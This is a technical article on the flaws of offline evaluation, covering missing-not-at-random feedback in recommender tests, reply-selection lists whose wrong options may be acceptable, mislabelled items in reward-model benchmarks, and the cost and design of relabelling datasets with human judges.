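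People can't click on an item that a site never showed them, yet standard scoring counts such an item as a wrong answer. What people see depends on the existing system, advertising, what is already popular, and sometimes timing. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a company system that limits how many notifications each person receives per day and resets the count every morning. Events early in the day are more likely to become notifications, so they collect more clicks, even if people would like the later ones just as much.

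People also choose what to rate. They mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, so their ratings of other films are missing, and many of those would have been lower. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. If ratings were missing purely at random, the remaining ones would be a small but fair sample.

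A test that hides part of a user's history also rewards systems for predicting what the user would have watched anyway. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) points out that this differs from helping someone find films they would enjoy. For that project, users of the film-rating site MovieLens judged pooled recommendations from many algorithms. When the methods were ranked by users' interest in watching the films, recommending popular films became one of the worst.

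### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Inverse-propensity weighting tries to correct for unequal exposure without collecting new judgements. The propensity $p_i$ is the chance that item $i$ was seen and so could enter the record. Each recorded item receives a weight of $1/p_i$. An item with a 10% chance of being seen counts ten times when it is in the record and not at all when it is missing, so on average it counts once. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied this idea, which comes from survey sampling and causal inference, to recommender systems. For recall, the weighted estimate is

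$$\frac{\sum_{\text{recorded items found}} 1/p_i}{\sum_{\text{all recorded items}} 1/p_i}.$$

Suppose a user would enjoy 200 films, 100 of them popular and 100 obscure. The user has a 50% chance of having seen each popular film and a 10% chance of having seen each obscure one, and records a "like" for every one of the 200 that they see. On average, the record then contains 50 popular films and 10 obscure ones. Two systems, A and B, recommend equally long lists:

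| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Popular films found, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Obscure films found, of 100 | 20 | 70 |
| True recall | 50% | 65% |
| Recorded films found, of 60 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 30 + 7 = 37 |
| Recall on the record | 70% | 62% |
| Weighted films found, of 200 | 40 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 100 | 30 × 2 + 7 × 10 = 130 |
| Weighted recall | 50% | 65% |

A scores higher on the unweighted record because that record contains half of the popular films but only a tenth of the obscure ones. Weighting recovers the true recall and the correct order of the systems.

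These are averages, and a single record could differ a lot from them. More than half of B's weighted total comes from seven obscure films. If the user had seen only four of them, B's total would drop from 130 to 100. The variance of the weighted total is the sum of $(1-p_i)/p_i$ over the films that the system finds. For B this is 60 × 1 + 70 × 9 = 690, which gives a standard deviation of about 26 films, or 13 points of recall if the denominator stays at 200. If each obscure film had only a 1% chance of being seen, the standard deviation would be 42 points. Averaging over many users reduces this noise, but real catalogues contain many items that almost nobody has seen, which increase it.

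A common remedy is to cap the weights. Capping them at 5 reduces the standard deviation of B's total from 26 films to 15, but the average totals become 90 for A and 95 for B, so most of B's real advantage disappears. Overestimating the propensity has a similar effect. An evaluator who believed that obscure films had a 20% chance of being seen would give them a weight of 5 and get the same totals. Weighting cannot correct for an item that had no chance of being seen, because it never appears in the record.

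Evaluators rarely know the propensities and have to estimate them. A small set of ratings for randomly chosen items can help, but *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such ratings are expensive and therefore scarce.

One dataset that has them is Coat, in which 290 people rated coats they had picked themselves and others chosen at random. Khatami and colleagues trained a model on the self-selected ratings to predict which coats people would rate 4 or 5 out of 5. They then scored it on several versions of the test data:

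| Test data | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen coats | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Self-selected coats | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Self-selected, corrected with inverse propensities | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Self-selected, resampled by the researchers' method | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen coat the person liked than to one they did not. Recall was more than three times as high on self-selected coats as on random ones. Inverse-propensity weighting removed nearly all of this error. The researchers' own method, which resamples the data to weaken the link between exposure and clicks, came closer on AUC and did about as well on recall. All four rows describe the same model, so the experiment does not show whether either correction would rank competing models correctly.

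### Comparing sparse records with dense feedback

A more direct test is to collect feedback on many items per user and check whether the systems keep their order. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) did this with two datasets in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They scored each system once on sparse historical records and once on dense feedback, then computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the systems.

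In the sparse test for MovieLens, systems trained on ratings from before a certain date had to predict later ones. The dense test used the extended dataset, in which 51 users had said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms recommended. The researchers used nDCG to compare 97 configurations of recommendation models. They also varied the sparse test by changing the length of the lists, the rating that counted as a success, and the set of films each system had to rank.

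These taus are for sparse tests that used the top 100 results and counted ratings of 3 or more as successes. The dense test counted a film as correct if the user was "very interested" in watching it.

| Films ranked in the sparse test | Tau with dense top 10 | Tau with dense top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All films the user had not yet rated | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 chosen with more weight on popular films | 0.29 | 0.18 |

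The best values any sparse test achieved on these two targets were 0.29 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41) and 0.43 (0.26 to 0.57). Ties aside, about 65% and 72% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. Sampling films by popularity gave the best agreement on short lists and the worst on long ones. When the bar was lowered to "interested", no sparse test had a tau above 0.12 with the dense top 10.

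The systems that users would have liked best did badly on the sparse records. Two versions of BiasedSVD, a model that learns from star ratings, came first and second on the dense top 10, with nDCG scores of 0.32 and 0.28. In the sparse test that agreed best with the dense top 10, they came 40th and 38th. Their best ranks in any sparse test were 23rd and 22nd. Three versions of fsSLIM, which learns from which films people rated and not from how many stars they gave, were near the top in both the dense and sparse tests. This is probably because the sparse test rewards predicting which films a user will go on to rate, which BiasedSVD does not learn to do.

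Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the dense test had only 51 users and many of the 97 configurations are small variations on the same model, so their order hardly matters. But Parajuli and colleagues suspect that the pooling used for the dense feedback favoured popular films, which would make the two tests agree more than they should.

#### Reversed rankings on KuaiRec

KuaiRec comes from a Chinese short-video platform and has much denser feedback. Its smaller table covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, with viewing records for 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. The larger table, which served as the sparse data, covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with records for 16.3% of the pairs. The measure of interest is the watch ratio, the time a person spent watching a video divided by its length.

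Every sparse design the researchers tried had a negative tau with every dense target, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.5, three quarters of all pairs are in the opposite order. The two BiasedSVD models again led the dense test when the target was videos that people had watched at least twice through. In the sparse test they scored almost zero and came 35th and 32nd of 123 configurations.

Parajuli and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but did not test them separately. Models built for star ratings may perform poorly on watch ratios in the sparse test. The data also lack a usable time order, so the researchers could not train on the past and test on the future as they had with MovieLens.

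The dense target also has weaknesses. A simple model called Bias, which ranks videos by their average watch ratio and so recommends much the same ones to everybody, came third. People can watch a ten-second clip twice more easily than a five-minute one, so a model might do well on this test by favouring short videos. The reversal shows that the two tests measure different things, but it does not prove that the dense test measures what people want.

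### Filling the gaps with inferred preferences

Dense feedback is expensive to collect, so some researchers propose having a language model infer it. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) first have a model read a user's past ratings and write a short description of their tastes, with instructions for judging new items. One description includes a liking for science fiction from the 1980s to the 2000s with complex stories, and a dislike of films without depth. The same model then grades items the user never rated, using the description, the user's rating history, or both. It grades only a pool of the top 100 results from 31 systems, and existing human ratings take priority over its grades.

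To validate the method, the researchers hid a fifth of each user's MovieLens ratings and had the model predict them for 500 users. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale with the rating history alone, 1.11 with the description alone, and 0.91 with both. The researchers also ranked the systems using the predicted ratings and compared that order with the one from the real ratings. For nDCG, tau was at least 0.98 in every case, and it was 1.00 when the model had both the description and the history.

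The high tau is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets of labels cover exactly the same films, and every other film counts as wrong in both. A system's score therefore depends largely on how many of the rated films it finds, whatever their grades. This would explain why the least accurate predictions, made from the description alone, still had a tau of 0.98. A judge that gave every rated film four stars might also preserve most of the order of the systems, and scoring one would show how much the predicted grades add.

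The order changed more when the model filled the gaps in the pool. Tau with the original order was between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on the metric and the model's input. Otero and Parapar argue that some change is desirable, since there would be no point in adding labels if the order stayed the same. To see whether the change was an improvement, they compared the order of the systems by score with the order by popularity of the films each system recommended. Tau between these two orders fell by about 0.20 when the input included both the description and the history. With the history alone, it fell by 0.09 under nDCG but rose by 0.04 under average precision. The researchers suggest that a list of well-known films in the prompt may make the model favor other well-known films.

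The benefit depends on the catalogue. Goodbooks contains only the 10,000 most popular books from a larger collection, so any new label goes to a book that is already popular. Adding the missing labels strengthened the link between popularity and nDCG by 0.02 to 0.18 on this dataset, while the link with average precision changed little. Otero and Parapar had predicted that popularity bias would not fall on Goodbooks.

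A weaker link with popularity also does not prove that the labels are better, because many films are popular because they are good. The model was validated on films that users chose to watch and rate, and it may be less accurate on the films they did not, which make up the gaps. Otero and Parapar also warn that an LLM judge might favour recommendations from systems that use language models themselves. The interest ratings from the 51 MovieLens users could test the labels more directly, since they include films that the users had not rated.

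## Choosing the wrong options when replies are ranked

A dialogue dataset records the reply somebody happened to give, although most remarks allow many sensible replies. Reply-selection tests reduce this problem by having the system choose from a short list, which contains the recorded reply and several others that count as wrong. The usual score is Recall@1. The system cannot be marked wrong for choosing a good reply that is not on the list, so the fairness of the test depends on which replies are used as the wrong options.

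Test builders have usually taken the wrong options at random from other conversations. This takes little effort, but Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) describe two problems with it in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, using the question "Do you have a car?" A system can reject "I play tennis" just because it has nothing to do with cars, and "I don't know", which turns up often in random samples, is an acceptable answer. Builders can make the options harder to reject by picking replies that resemble the recorded one, but this also makes them more likely to be acceptable.

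### Human scores on random lists

Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave people lists of five replies, one recorded and four random. The conversations came from film subtitles, Twitter and the Ubuntu support corpus. The participants were 145 paid online workers and eight student volunteers who knew Ubuntu's technical terms. The researchers compared the participants with a neural network close to the state of the art.

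| | Films, Recall@1 | Films, Recall@2 | Twitter, Recall@1 | Twitter, Recall@2 | Ubuntu, Recall@1 | Ubuntu, Recall@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 65.9% | 79.8% | 74.1% | 82.3% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Student experts | 69.7% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 98.4% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Neural network | 50.6% | 74.9% | 66.9% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 83.7% |

The Ubuntu figures for paid workers leave out ten who claimed to know the software well, but those ten scored no better (52.0%). On Ubuntu, "human performance" could mean 53% (paid workers) or 84% (students), and the network scores between the two. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the students also spent about 50% longer on the survey.

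Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the random options may be reasonable replies. To see how much acceptable options could matter, suppose a list has $n$ options and each wrong one has an independent chance $u$ of being acceptable. Like a perfect ranker, a judge who recognises all $m$ acceptable replies on a list picks the recorded one with probability $1/m$. Averaged over many lists, the judge's expected Recall@1 is

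$$\frac{1-(1-u)^n}{nu}.$$

| Chance that a wrong option is acceptable | 2 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The students' film scores fit this model closely. With $u$ at 18%, it predicts a Recall@1 of 70% and a Recall@2 of 95%, and the students scored 69.7% and 94.0%. Acceptable wrong options could therefore explain nearly all their misses on films, where many lines are short and generic. The Ubuntu results must have another cause, because a $u$ that gives a Recall@1 of 84% would give a Recall@2 of almost 99%, but the students reached only 88%. In about three quarters of their Ubuntu misses, they ranked the recorded reply third or lower, probably because they had misread the conversation or the recorded reply made little sense. With only eight students, the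 margins of error are 3 to 10 points, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

People did much worse on a list of ten. *Game-Based Video-Context Dialogue* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) collected live chat about a football video game and asked people to pick the recorded comment, given the preceding video and chat. On 100 lists, people had a Recall@1 of about 55%, and the best model had 22%. Pasunuru and Bansal call the wrong options "tricky" and treat the 33-point gap as room for models to improve. But they drew those options at random from chat about other videos of the same game, and a short cheer or complaint can fit many moments in a match.

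If people recognised every acceptable comment, a $u$ of 14% would be enough to produce the 55%. In a separate check of 100 recorded comments, human judges found 10 that were not relevant to the video or chat. If people got no credit for lists whose recorded comment was irrelevant, the required $u$ would fall to about 12%. The best model still has plenty of room to improve, but 55% could be close to the highest score a system can reach by understanding the conversation.

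### Removing unrelated and acceptable options

Sato and colleagues tried to avoid both faults of random lists by choosing related replies and then removing the acceptable ones. They started with the opening turns of everyday English conversations and built each list as follows:

1. Search a collection of film subtitles for ten utterances that share content words with the recorded reply.
2. Mix in the recorded reply and have five crowd workers score each candidate from 1 (not appropriate at all) to 5 (clearly appropriate), or 0 if it is ungrammatical.
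3. Remove any utterance that at least three workers scored 3 or higher, and any that at least three scored 0.
4. Discard the whole question if at least three workers gave the recorded reply 3 or lower.
5. Combine the recorded reply with three of the remaining utterances.

If enough wrong options were left over, the researchers took some of the acceptable utterances they had removed and made them the correct answers to new questions. The final set has 1,019 questions. In one, a passer-by has agreed to take a photograph for somebody and learned which button to press. In the recorded reply, the passer-by asks whether the camera needs focusing, and one wrong option is "Do not lose your focus!"

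Matching words is much less useful on these lists. A simple system that compares the words of the conversation with those of each candidate chose correctly 46.1% of the time, down from 67.1% with random options, where chance is 25%. Some of the options counted as wrong are probably acceptable, because a reply stays on the list even if two of the five workers gave it a passing score. Agreement between workers on whether a reply was appropriate was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

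Sato and colleagues wanted the test to identify promising dialogue systems before people rated them. They trained ten systems that write replies, and counted the candidate each system gave the highest probability as its choice. They compared the test's ranking of the systems with people's ratings of the replies that the systems wrote for 56 conversations. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48. It averaged 0.43 for 100 test sets with random options, and ranged from −0.36 to 0.35 for four metrics that measure word overlap with the recorded reply. The correlation between two halves of the human ratings was 0.87.

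This is weak evidence that filtering improves the ranking of systems. With only ten systems, a correlation of 0.48 is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and some of the random test sets produced higher correlations. Correlations for the random sets ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 depending on which options the researchers drew, so a single random draw is not a reliable way to choose between systems.

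### Marking every appropriate reply

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that each turn has one correct reply. Other researchers had paid people to write extra replies, but this Amazon team used replies that several programs had generated during real conversations with Alexa. Annotators saw all the candidates for a turn and marked every one that was relevant and did not contradict what the system had said earlier. They could also reject them all.

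The test set has 142 conversations, with 2,995 appropriate replies and 6,298 inappropriate ones. There are 5.36 replies per turn on average, so the set has about 1,730 turns. Of these, 309 had no appropriate replies, and the rest averaged about 2.1.

The researchers then trained the same ranking model on several versions of the training data and measured how often its first choice was a reply that the annotators had accepted:

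| Correct replies in training | Wrong replies in training | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| One per turn | Random, from other conversations | 0.488 |
| One per turn | Random, half from the same conversation | 0.506 |
| One per turn | Correct replies with some words replaced | 0.532 |
| One per turn | Replies similar to the correct one | 0.533 |
| One per turn | Candidates that annotators rejected | 0.628 |
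| All that annotators accepted | Candidates that annotators rejected | 0.659 |

Picking a reply at random would succeed roughly 40% of the time, so the model trained on random wrong options beat chance by less than 10 points. Using rejected candidates instead added 14 points, and using all the accepted replies added another 3. Learning to spot a reply from another conversation evidently did little to help the model choose among replies written for the same conversation.

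Part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' standard, since the training and test labels came from the same process. That standard may also have shifted. Annotators accepted 32% of the replies in the test conversations but 19% in the training conversations, a large difference for a random split. Hedayatnia and colleagues could not release the data because of users' privacy, so the difference is hard to investigate.

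### How researchers use the format now

Researchers were still setting next-utterance tests in 2025 and 2026, but many of these tests no longer use a list of candidate replies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) has models write a user's next turn and compares these turns with what the person wrote on Reddit or to a chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators see the recorded human turn beside one from a model. The candidates include two controls, a paraphrase of the recorded turn, which received the highest marks, and a random turn, which received the lowest. *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (2026) still constructs wrong continuations, but uses them to train models that predict what a user will say next.

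Researchers who still use lists of options tend to control how difficult the wrong ones are. *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (2025) has models choose which of two sentences continues a story, and varies how closely the wrong one resembles the story. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) converts open questions into multiple-choice ones. Its researchers suspected that models might reject random answers as irrelevant without knowing the right one, so they also had a language model write plausible wrong answers.

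The recorded utterance remains the right target for research into what people say. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) compares the sentence endings that speakers produced with model-generated alternatives, which may be acceptable but which the speakers did not choose.

### Wrong labels in reward-model tests

Testing reward models is the closest modern counterpart of reply selection. Reward models score replies by how much people would probably prefer them, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. A typical test item has a prompt, a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" one. The model succeeds if it scores the chosen reply higher, so its accuracy is Recall@1 on a list of two. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses three rejected replies per prompt, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

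People who build these tests face the same dilemma when choosing wrong options. *RewardBench* (2024) includes rejected replies that look good but answer a different prompt. In one item, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The rejected reply, apparently written for a question about warping, gives detailed advice that also solves the user's problem. The chosen reply recommends little more than a smooth surface and suitable material.

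#### Searching for wrong labels with many models

That example comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, who ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They looked for items where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the label. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and fits a curve to each item, giving the probability that a model of that ability agrees with the label:

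$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ controls the steepness of the curve. The probability is close to $c$ for very weak models and $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item with $d$ fixed at 1 and again with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second curve fitted better. Before doing so, they removed items that nearly all told them nothing about ability, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer. Adding up their counts for each benchmark gives these totals:

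| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged | Part with the highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) | Precise instructions, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) | Hard chat, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (8.7%) | Knowledge, 14% |
| Three tests of science and mathematics | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) | Graduate-level science, 4% |

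A flag does not prove that a label is wrong. After reading strong models' arguments for each side, GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. At these rates, about 6.6% of all fitted items would be faulty, and over 40% of the faulty items would have no flag.

RM-Bench's hard chat items show how a rule for constructing test items can produce bad labels. Each item pairs a very short chosen reply with a long, well-formatted rejected one that contains a deliberate error, to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. Some of the chosen replies are too short to be useful. In an item that asks how to make escargot, the chosen reply summarises the recipe in one sentence, while the rejected one gives ingredients, quantities and an oven temperature. Every generative model in the study disagreed with the label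 on this item and 26 others. Land and Bikel checked all 27 by hand and found that 22 were labelled wrongly and five were matters of taste.

In an item about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen reply claims that women are expected to lead meetings. The labels came from GPT-4, which had scored that reply higher. Other errors were copied unchecked from older datasets into the newer benchmarks.

The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. If the same rates held on RewardBench 2, where 10.1% of items are flagged, this agreement alone would put it 4 points ahead of an equally good rival, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

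GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged. The strong models could still share a bias. They can also all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which may have happened on the six graduate-level science questions that the method flagged.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a much more favourable check of RewardBench. Three doctoral students judged 50 of the items that the paper's ten best models missed most often, and the majority agreed with the label on 49 of them. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can miss a correctly labelled item that is too hard for it, whereas Land and Bikel looked for disagreement that grows with ability. Still, the check is good evidence that a model's failures on RewardBench are not mostly label errors.

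#### Human preferences with disputed errors

The benchmarks above often derive labels from rules or automatic judges, whereas Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched its 8,552 test pairs for labels that conflict with those on similar conversations. They flagged 450 pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini confirmed 191 errors. It found fault with 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones.

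The 18.4% error rate depends heavily on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the comparisons, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. All three agreed on just 38 errors, a fifth of Gemini's count. If the same fraction held for random pairs, their error rate would drop to about 4%. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, which suggests that many of the disputed pairs contain two replies of similar quality.

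Correcting the confirmed errors did not change the ranking in this study. Song and colleagues trained one model on four versions of the training data and scored the four resulting models on the original test set, then on a version where they had reversed 142 labels and removed 49 faulty pairs. The scores rose from 68.5–69.0% to 69.2–69.8%. But four versions of one model probably make similar mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about reward models from different developers. If the true error rate is near 18%, the corrected test set also still contains most of its errors.

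#### Agreement between annotators

Some newer benchmarks report how often their annotators agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests replies about images, used three annotators per item and dropped comparisons where the majority saw a tie or all three disagreed. Improving the instructions raised unanimous agreement on whether a reply was correct from 61% to 75%. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) used three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them to rank long research reports. Discussion raised their agreement from 63% to about 85%, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved.

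Annotators who agree after discussion do not provide independent evidence, because one may have persuaded the others. Discarding close cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it makes the test easier than real use, where a reward model must often score two replies of similar quality.

### Checking a sample before trusting a ceiling

Before treating a human score as the most a system can achieve, an evaluator should check the wrong options in a sample of lists. Judges read each list without being told which reply was recorded, and mark every reply they would accept. A list with $m$ acceptable replies scores $1/m$ if the recorded reply is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the best expected Recall@1 without assuming that every wrong option has the same chance of being acceptable.

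Even a small sample can be useful. Fifty lists of ten contain 450 wrong options. If judges accepted all the recorded replies and 12% of the wrong options, the earlier formula would give a ceiling of about 60%, with a range of roughly 54% to 68% from sampling error. A model that scored 55% would then be near the estimated ceiling, but would seem far below it to someone who assumed the ceiling was 100%.

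For pairs of replies, let $w$ be the share of reversed labels and $t$ the share of pairs where neither reply is better. A perfect reward model gets the reversed pairs wrong and half of the tied ones right, so its expected accuracy is

$$1 - w - \frac{t}{2}.$$

With 3% reversed labels and 4% ties, a reward model that always picks the better reply and guesses on ties would be expected to score 95%. A model that scored 98% would have to agree with some of the reversed labels, even if it guessed every tie correctly, so its developers should check whether the test items were in its training data.

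## Relabelling with human judges

A judge can read every reply on a list of ten, but a COCO caption has 5,000 candidate images. Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Crisscrossed Captions* that five ratings for every possible pair of items in COCO's validation and test sets would take about 4.5 billion judgements. Only small collections can be labelled in full. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) introduces one, CapRetrieval, in which annotators labelled every pair of query and passage on a three-point scale. With larger collections, evaluators have to judge a pool of promising candidates and count the remaining items as wrong.

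### Choices to make before judging starts

Parekh and colleagues added ratings to COCO to create CrissCrossed Captions (CxC). Chun and colleagues later relabelled part of the COCO test set more thoroughly to produce ECCV Caption. Yan and colleagues collected preference judgements to find the best passage for each of 50 TREC questions.

| | Parekh and colleagues | Chun and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
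|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | COCO validation and test sets | 1,333 captions, 1,261 images | 50 questions |
| Source of candidates | Similar captions and similar images | Top 5 from each of five models | Top 10 from each TREC entry, after grading |
| Judgement | Rating from 0 to 5 | Four-point scale | Better of two |
| Judges per pair | 5 | 1 | 1, with the final round repeated |
| Judgements | 1,335,475 | 43,200 | 10,697 |
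| Judges | In-house staff | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |

An evaluator with a limited budget should sample the queries and keep all the candidates. Chun and colleagues used about 5% of the COCO test captions and 25% of the images as queries, but their systems still had to search the full test set, so each query stayed as hard as before. Judging the top five results for every query would have involved 750,000 pairs and cost almost $60,000.

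The systems that propose candidates should differ from one another, because similar systems propose many of the same items. ECCV Caption used five models that match images and captions. PVSE, PCME and VSRN were trained only on COCO, while ViLT and CLIP were trained on much larger collections. Chun and colleagues compared how each pair of models ordered its top 25 images. Kendall's tau was 0.43 for PVSE and PCME, about 0.26 between each of those and VSRN, and at most 0.12 for any pair that included ViLT or CLIP.

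The right pool depth depends on how quickly acceptable items run out. For ECCV Caption, workers still accepted 61% to 69% of the results that the five models ranked fifth, so many acceptable items must lie below the cut-off. One way to set the depth with little extra labelling is to judge results much further down the ranking for a few queries, then place the cut-off where acceptance becomes rare.

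Extra judges per item reduce random mistakes. If each judge errs 20% of the time, a majority vote of three independent judges is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 6%. The added accuracy helps most when others will reuse the labels for years. For a single comparison of two systems, the money is often better spent on extra queries, since random mistakes partly average out across queries and an evaluator can correct for a known error rate. Neither approach settles a real disagreement about what counts as acceptable.

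#### Controls and cost

Each ECCV Caption task had 20 pairs, including one original COCO pair and one random pair as controls. When a worker got a control wrong, the researchers checked the task by hand. They rejected 807 of 2,969 submitted tasks, or 27%. They approved 58% of the tasks from the 12 workers who submitted more than 25 each, compared with 77% from workers who submitted one. This is a good reason to limit how many tasks each worker can do.

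The approved tasks cost about $2,550 with platform fees, or 6 cents per pair. In the first of two rounds, workers also had to explain doubtful answers. Chun and colleagues found the explanations less useful than they had hoped and dropped them, which helped cut the cost of a task from $1.65 to $0.78. They had set the pay from a pilot in which a task took four to eight minutes. In the second round, tasks took almost 14 minutes on average and workers received $0.65 for each, which is less than $3 an hour unless much of that time was breaks. Paying a fair wage could cost several times more.

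Yan and colleagues spent almost 36 cents on each preference judgement. They paid $2.40 for ten comparisons, or 24 cents each, but a third of the $3,830 total went on interface tests and on work by people who failed the controls. The cost per judgement is not directly comparable with that of checking a caption against a photograph, because reading two passages takes longer.

### When to compare items side by side

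Grading needs one judgement per item and identifies every acceptable item in the pool. A preference judgement shows only which of two items is better, and both may be bad. Preference judgements are worth the extra money when many items share the top grade and the evaluator wants to know which is best. Yan and colleagues used both methods. They started with the passages that TREC assessors had given the top grade, and added passages with lower grades only if fewer than five had the top grade. This gave between 5 and 130 passages per question, with a median of 15.

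Labels for the best item may also stay valid longer. An unjudged result from a new system makes them wrong only if it is better than every passage already judged, which Yan and colleagues describe as a much higher bar than being relevant. But a much stronger system will often return such results, as the rankers in the earlier MS MARCO tournament did.

#### Saving comparisons

Comparing every pair in a pool of $K$ items takes $K(K-1)/2$ judgements. Finding the best item with fewer is a version of the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner must pick the best of several options but sees only the winners of noisy two-way contests. Yan and colleagues looked for a method that could cope with near-ties and would not need dozens of different judges for the same pair. They chose one that Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker had published with their work on top-k preferences:

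1. Pair each item at random with seven others, and have a worker judge each pair.
2. Keep the items that won at least half of their comparisons.
3. Repeat until nine or fewer items remain.
4. Judge every pair of the remaining items, and return the item with the most wins, or several if they tie.

The first round takes about $7K/2$ judgements. Each round removes roughly half the items, so the pruning rounds together take fewer than about $7K$ judgements. The last step adds at most 36.

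| Items in the pool | Every pair once | With pruning (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 80 |
| 30 | 435 | 185 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 670 |
| 130 | 8,385 | 880 |

Pruning saves little work for a pool of the median size but about nine tenths of the work for the largest. Across the 50 questions, the method needed 9,713 judgements. Judging every pair once would have taken at least 23,800, which is the total if all the pools were the same size. Unequal pools need more.

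The method often misses the best item. Yan and colleagues simulated 100 strictly ranked items, with the better item winning 75% of comparisons. The method returned the best item in 502 of 1,000 runs, using 599 to 759 comparisons per run. Three other dueling-bandit algorithms used 1,000 comparisons per run and found the best item in 108 to 141 runs. More than half of the method's wrong answers were the second- or third-best item, so its errors tend to be small.

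In the simulation, repeating the last step barely changed how often the method found the best item, but it cut the number of wrong items returned from 995 to 780. With human judges, the two final rounds often disagreed on the winner, and combining them reduced the number of first-placed passages from 75 to 66. It may be safer to treat the top two or three passages as correct than to rely on a single winner.

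### How many matches COCO was missing

The ECCV Caption workers chose between "100% YES", "Partially YES, but", "Mostly NO, because" and "100% NO". There was no middle option because Chun and colleagues feared workers would choose "Not Sure" for everything. The researchers counted both yes answers as positive, which gave 21,995 positives among the 43,200 pairs. They then added the positive pairs from CxC.

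| | COCO | CxC | ECCV Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted images for 1,332 captions | 1,332 | 1,895 | 11,279 |
| Accepted captions for 1,261 images | 6,305 | 8,906 | 22,550 |
| Precision, caption queries | 96.4% | 93.2% | |
| Precision, image queries | 96.9% | 95.5% | |
| Recall, caption queries | 13.8% | 16.1% | |
| Recall, image queries | 21.1% | 23.0% | |

In ECCV Caption, the average caption has 8.5 accepted images instead of one, and the average image has 17.9 accepted captions instead of five. Precision is the share of a dataset's labels that the ECCV Caption workers accepted, and recall is the share of accepted pairs that the dataset already included. Both measures cover only pairs that the workers saw.

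These increases depend on a lenient cut-off. Of the results that the five models placed first, workers gave 48% to 54% a full yes and another 32% to 34% a partial one. Chun and colleagues show some of the mistakes that counted as correct, including a baseball bat in place of a tennis racquet and one man in place of two. If only a full yes counted, the models' success rates would fall from 81–86% to about 50%, which is still far above most of the models' Recall@1 on COCO.

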